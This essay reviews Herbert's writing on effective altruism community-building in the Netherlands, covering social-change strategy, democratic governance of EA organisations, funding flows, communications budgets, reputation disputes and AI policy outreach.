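In 2023, after just over a year of running EAN, Herbert published a post on community-building strategy. He started from the claim that EA is an attempt at social change, meaning a significant alteration of a society's institutions, behaviour or relationships. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, had recently argued that it should aspire to be a field, like medicine or economics, and not a social movement. Herbert thought that community builders needed a shared vocabulary to discuss this, and he took one from a briefing that separates four approaches:

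- Movement support mobilises the public through protest, campaigns and grassroots organising.
- Field building creates a body of knowledge and trains people to use it.
- Network development connects people and organisations with a common goal.
- Promoting the uptake of practices means getting existing organisations to work differently.

He then estimated how four historical efforts had divided their energy, and did the same for EA:

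| | Movement support | Field building | Network development | Uptake of practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civil rights movement | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Public health | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Creation of the United Nations | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Fair trade | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| EA in 2023 | 20% | 40% | 35% | 5% |
| EA as Herbert would like it | 25% | 50% | 15% | 10% |

Herbert based his estimate of EA's current mix on "little more than vibes", and the historical figures are subjective too. His main proposal was to cut networking by more than half. When he talked to other effective altruists, he often wondered whether they had asked anyone outside EA for an opinion. He also wanted thousands of people a year to complete an introductory course in the Netherlands, but the national total has since fallen.

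One commenter would not have cut networking, because networks help to build both fields and movements. This is a serious problem for a plan that treats the four approaches as separate budgets. The later Bath interviews are also evidence against the cut, since participants gave the community so much credit.

In *How can EA bring about the social change it desires?* (Herbert, 2023), published that December, he tried to find out which approaches to social change work. He took 16 historical examples from a list by Mark Lutter, founder of the Charter Cities Institute, and asked ChatGPT to label the main approaches used in each and then judge which had succeeded. Success meant changing behaviour or beliefs by at least 15%, in more than a quarter of the population, for at least ten years. Seven of the nine successful examples had used movement support. Herbert counted this as some evidence for keeping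 the movement side of EA strong, but warned that he had not checked ChatGPT's answers and that the method was probably fundamentally flawed.

The warning was justified, because his tally has 23 primary approaches for 16 examples and its percentages add up to 111%. Movement support is still the most common approach in a recount of his table, but the recount doesn't show that it works best. Movement support succeeded in 7 of the 10 cases that used it, and field building in 5 of 7, which is about the same rate. The definition of success also favours mass movements, because a group that changes a country through its elites will usually not meet it. The Mont Pelerin Society, a group of free-market intellectuals, didn't meet it, although Herbert thought neoliberalism should have.

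A commenter called Vaipan asked whether EA could mobilise the public without first becoming more diverse. Herbert replied that EA was already a movement, both by MacAskill's earlier definition and according to the press, but this didn't answer Vaipan's question.

### Democracy and the flow of money

Herbert and Bækkelie (2025), in *Don't Panic About Democracy in EA*, described how EA Norway gives its members control. Anyone aged 15 or over who supports its goals can join for a small annual fee, and about 300 people have. Members hold a general assembly once a year to review the accounts and elect the board, along with two community liaisons who hear members' complaints in confidence. The board oversees a general secretary, who runs the organisation day to day. EA Norway had 3.25 full-time posts and a budget of about €320,000, which made it larger than EAN. Herbert and Bækkelie argued that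 its steady funding, and its success in helping members with careers and donations, should reassure people who expect democracy to slow an organisation down.

Patrick Gruban, who had co-directed EA Germany, which has a similar structure, had a less encouraging experience. The general assembly took more work than running a nonprofit without members, yet the members had little influence on decisions. EA Germany's programmes were also meant for people at an earlier stage than the members who paid the fees. And he feared that a membership organisation would find it hard to close down, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. Herbert answered that he had only wanted to show that democracy can work reasonably well, and that Gruban was mainly questioning the value of national organisations. That is true of part of Gruban's comment, but his point about the work required by the assembly is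 an objection to democracy itself.

A commenter called Jason raised a further problem with the evidence. A small country may have room for only one national EA organisation, so funders might support EA Norway because it is the only one, rather than because they like how it is run. This seems right. The Norwegian case shows that a democratic EA organisation can survive and do decent work, but not that democracy improved it.

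In a May 2025 comment on *Debate Poll*, a forum discussion about electing some of EA's leaders, Herbert suggested extending the model to the top of the movement. National organisations would send delegates to an international assembly, which would elect CEA's board. His biggest worry about democracy was that it could be slow. He thought EA's shift towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, might have taken much longer or never happened if members had been in charge. If longtermism is true, he said, that delay would have been a disaster.

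Another commenter feared that members would vote for activities that benefited themselves rather than the poor, animals or future generations. Herbert replied that the current leaders face the same temptation, and that members would at least have a way to correct them. He has said he likes the idea of a membership association for EAN too. In 2026, however, EAN's board and managers were still choosing new board members.

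A change to EA's guiding principles illustrates what Herbert dislikes about the present system. He preferred the older list, partly because it had less jargon, but he objected mainly because CEA had changed it without notice or discussion. Agnes Stenlund of CEA explained that the aim was to match the principles CEA had already published elsewhere. She had also left out a paragraph on collaborative spirit by mistake, and put it back. Public criticism got this error fixed without a vote, but it gave the critics no say over the list itself.

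In 2026 Herbert compared how money moves through EA and other movements. Amnesty International's national sections sent just over a third of what they raised to its international budget in 2013, and Greenpeace works in a similar way. Because the sections fund the centre, they have a formal say in how it is run. In EA, most of the money flows the other way, from Coefficient Giving through CEA to national and local groups. Herbert could not find a published figure for the share of CEA's budget that reaches these groups.

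The comparison helps explain why national groups have so little power over CEA. It also suggests that electing CEA's board would change less than Herbert hopes, since the new board would still need a funder who agreed with it. Around 2020, even EA Norway's fees only roughly covered the cost of its general assembly, and most of its money came from CEA.

Herbert proposed membership fees as a solution. He pointed to the Dutch mountaineering association, which collects about €4 million a year from around 80,000 members, even though the Netherlands is very flat. Jason replied that members expect services in return, and that charging for courses or events would put off people in their twenties, when most people discover EA. Herbert then suggested keeping the main activities free and offering an optional supporter membership at €50 a year, which he thought would leave €30 to €40 after costs.

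At that rate, EAN would need between 4,900 and 6,600 supporters to cover its budget of about €197,000. If all of its roughly 750 active members joined, they would contribute €22,500 to €30,000. That would pay for the office and the support for local organisers, but EAN would still depend on CEA for its salaries.

### How much to spend on communications

Herbert thinks that EA explains itself badly to outsiders, and that people should first hear about it from organisations that share its ideas and not from its critics. In 2026 he used public information to estimate that marketing and communications made up about 4% of CEA's spending in 2025. He would raise this to 10%, or perhaps 15%. On CEA's operational spending of $21.8 million, the amounts are:

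| Share of spending | Amount | Increase over the 4% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $0.87 million | none |
| 10% | $2.18 million | $1.31 million |
| 15% | $3.27 million | $2.40 million |

For comparison, he cited 80,000 Hours, which has spent about 11–16% of its budget on marketing since 2022, and Giving What We Can, which spends roughly 13%. Both depend on attracting many users or donors, so one would expect them to spend more on marketing than an organisation that also funds groups and runs conferences.

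Herbert would take most of the money from events, which made up about half of CEA's budget in 2023 and mainly serve people already in the movement. If events still made up half of the total in 2025, they cost about $10.9 million, and taking the whole increase from them would cut their funding by 12% to 22%. The percentage would probably be higher, because CEA has since reduced its spending on events. The cut could also affect conferences like EAN's own, which CEA pays for.

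CEA has answered that it is constrained by hiring, not money. In *Building sustainable momentum*, its progress report on 2025, CEA admitted that it had struggled to expand its marketing and communications team, even as its total headcount rose from 42 to 66. It also said that its efforts to improve EA's image among outsiders had not yet produced significant results. This lack of results may be the bigger difficulty for Herbert, since more money would not obviously help until CEA knows what works.

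Herbert accepted that hiring might be the problem, but suspected that CEA was being too demanding. He had heard that CEA wanted people who were both good at communications and fully familiar with EA. He suggested that it use agencies or contractors, or pay for communications staff in national groups. He also noted that EAN had achieved results it was happy with on a far smaller budget.

Herbert had already tried to help with the staff shortage. He wrote in February 2025 that EAN had spent considerable time designing a fellowship to train people for communications jobs, but had failed to get funding for it. Gruban thought the idea could work if it introduced experienced professionals to EA, but warned that a strategist, a press officer and a digital marketer need different skills.

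A comment on CEA's 2025 growth figures, apparently by Herbert, suggests a sensible way to test such spending. An organisation would track the direct cost per new participant separately from the total cost, which includes general advertising. If it advertises more and the total cost per participant stays level or falls, the advertising is probably bringing people in. CEA could try this on a small scale with a few agencies or national groups before moving $1 million or more out of events. The trial would also show whether hiring really is the obstacle.

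### Reputation and mass appeal

Herbert published his most popular short post in June 2024, during a dispute over Manifest, a conference that its organisers had promoted on the EA Forum. They had invited Richard Hanania, an American writer whose past remarks many people consider racist, and had at first listed him as a speaker. Herbert told readers who were baffled by the discussion that Forum users are only a subset of the EA community. He said that most of the effective altruists he knew in person would find it "ridiculous" to give Hanania a platform, and he urged people who agreed not to leave the Forum.

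Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, had a different impression from talking to hundreds of organisers over the years. He thought they were more reluctant to police who attends other people's events than the Forum discussion suggested. He also thought people found it easier to complain publicly about Hanania's attendance than to defend it. Herbert replied that the issue was whether to give Hanania a platform and whether people could reasonably object when someone did, not whether he attended.

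Herbert and Habryka were both generalising from people they knew, and Herbert conceded that he had no great evidence. Habryka suspected that European effective altruists cared more about controlling access and reputation than Americans did. If so, each could have been right about his own acquaintances. David Moss supplied survey data showing that people who posted or commented on the Forum were less likely than those who did not to call themselves left-wing (27.8% against 37.8%) and more likely to choose centre-left (41.2% against 34.9%). This fits Herbert's claim that the Forum is unrepresentative, but the data are not directly about Hanania.

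Herbert had found a more hopeful example of public outreach three months earlier, when the School for Moral Ambition launched. He recommended it to anyone who wanted to see what "making EA enormous" might look like. It had gained 13,800 LinkedIn followers in the 90 days before its launch, compared with 1,200 for 80,000 Hours and 137 for EAN. He credited media coverage, a big budget and above all Rutger Bregman, who had over 200,000 followers. But Bregman's book criticised EA over the disgraced cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and Herbert regretted that the scandal had cost the movement a potential ally.

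A commenter called NickLaing warned that attention on social media is not the same as a committed community. Chris Leong argued that EA had less need to become a mass movement because the School now filled most of that gap, and that competing with it would mean watering down EA's ideas. Herbert agreed in January 2025. This was slightly at odds with EAN's push for growth that year, though EAN was not aiming for anything close to mass appeal.

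The Dutch community also seems to want a balance between growth and depth. In 2023 Herbert asked its WhatsApp group how large the community should ideally be, and 24 of 28 voters chose more than 1% of the population, or over 170,000 people. The commenter titotal pointed out that this question measured whether people wanted others to share their values. When Herbert asked instead what EAN should prioritise, 16 of 27 voters chose a balance and 6 chose growth.

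### Artificial intelligence

Herbert has written much less about AI itself than about how EA tries to influence AI policy. In September 2023, Politico published a critical article about EA's role in British politics. Herbert worried that EA relied too heavily on the "inside game", meaning quiet work with decision-makers, and that such coverage would make officials wary of the movement. He also thought it was probably morally wrong to try to guide society without broad public participation, even if the inside game was the best way to reduce existential risk.

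A commenter, Daniel_Eth, replied that hostile articles were a result of success, and that opponents would attack a public campaign too, calling it an uninformed mob. Others thought that the British government's new concern about AI was worth a few bad headlines. These are good answers to the worry about reputation, but nobody in the discussion really answered the moral objection, which Herbert repeated several times.

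In his other contributions, Herbert mostly passes on information. In May 2024, he shared the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. In 2026, he summarised US polls taken before and after what he called the "Coxon-resignation". The share of Americans who wanted the government to treat AI harms as a top priority had risen from 36% to 43% in about two weeks. About 80% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans said they were concerned about AI, which he described as the first significant partisan gap since June. He later accepted that "significant" was too vague, but maintained that the gap had grown.

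Herbert does not seem to have published his own estimate of the risk from AI, or a forecast of when very advanced systems will arrive. His remarks on policy suggest that he takes the risk seriously, as does the draft programme for EAGxUtrecht that he posted in March 2024. The draft gave 45% of the content to longtermist subjects and half of that to AI risk, so AI risk made up about 22.5% of the programme, slightly more than animal welfare at 21%. But the programme is weak evidence of his own views, because it was a team's first draft for a conference with a varied audience.
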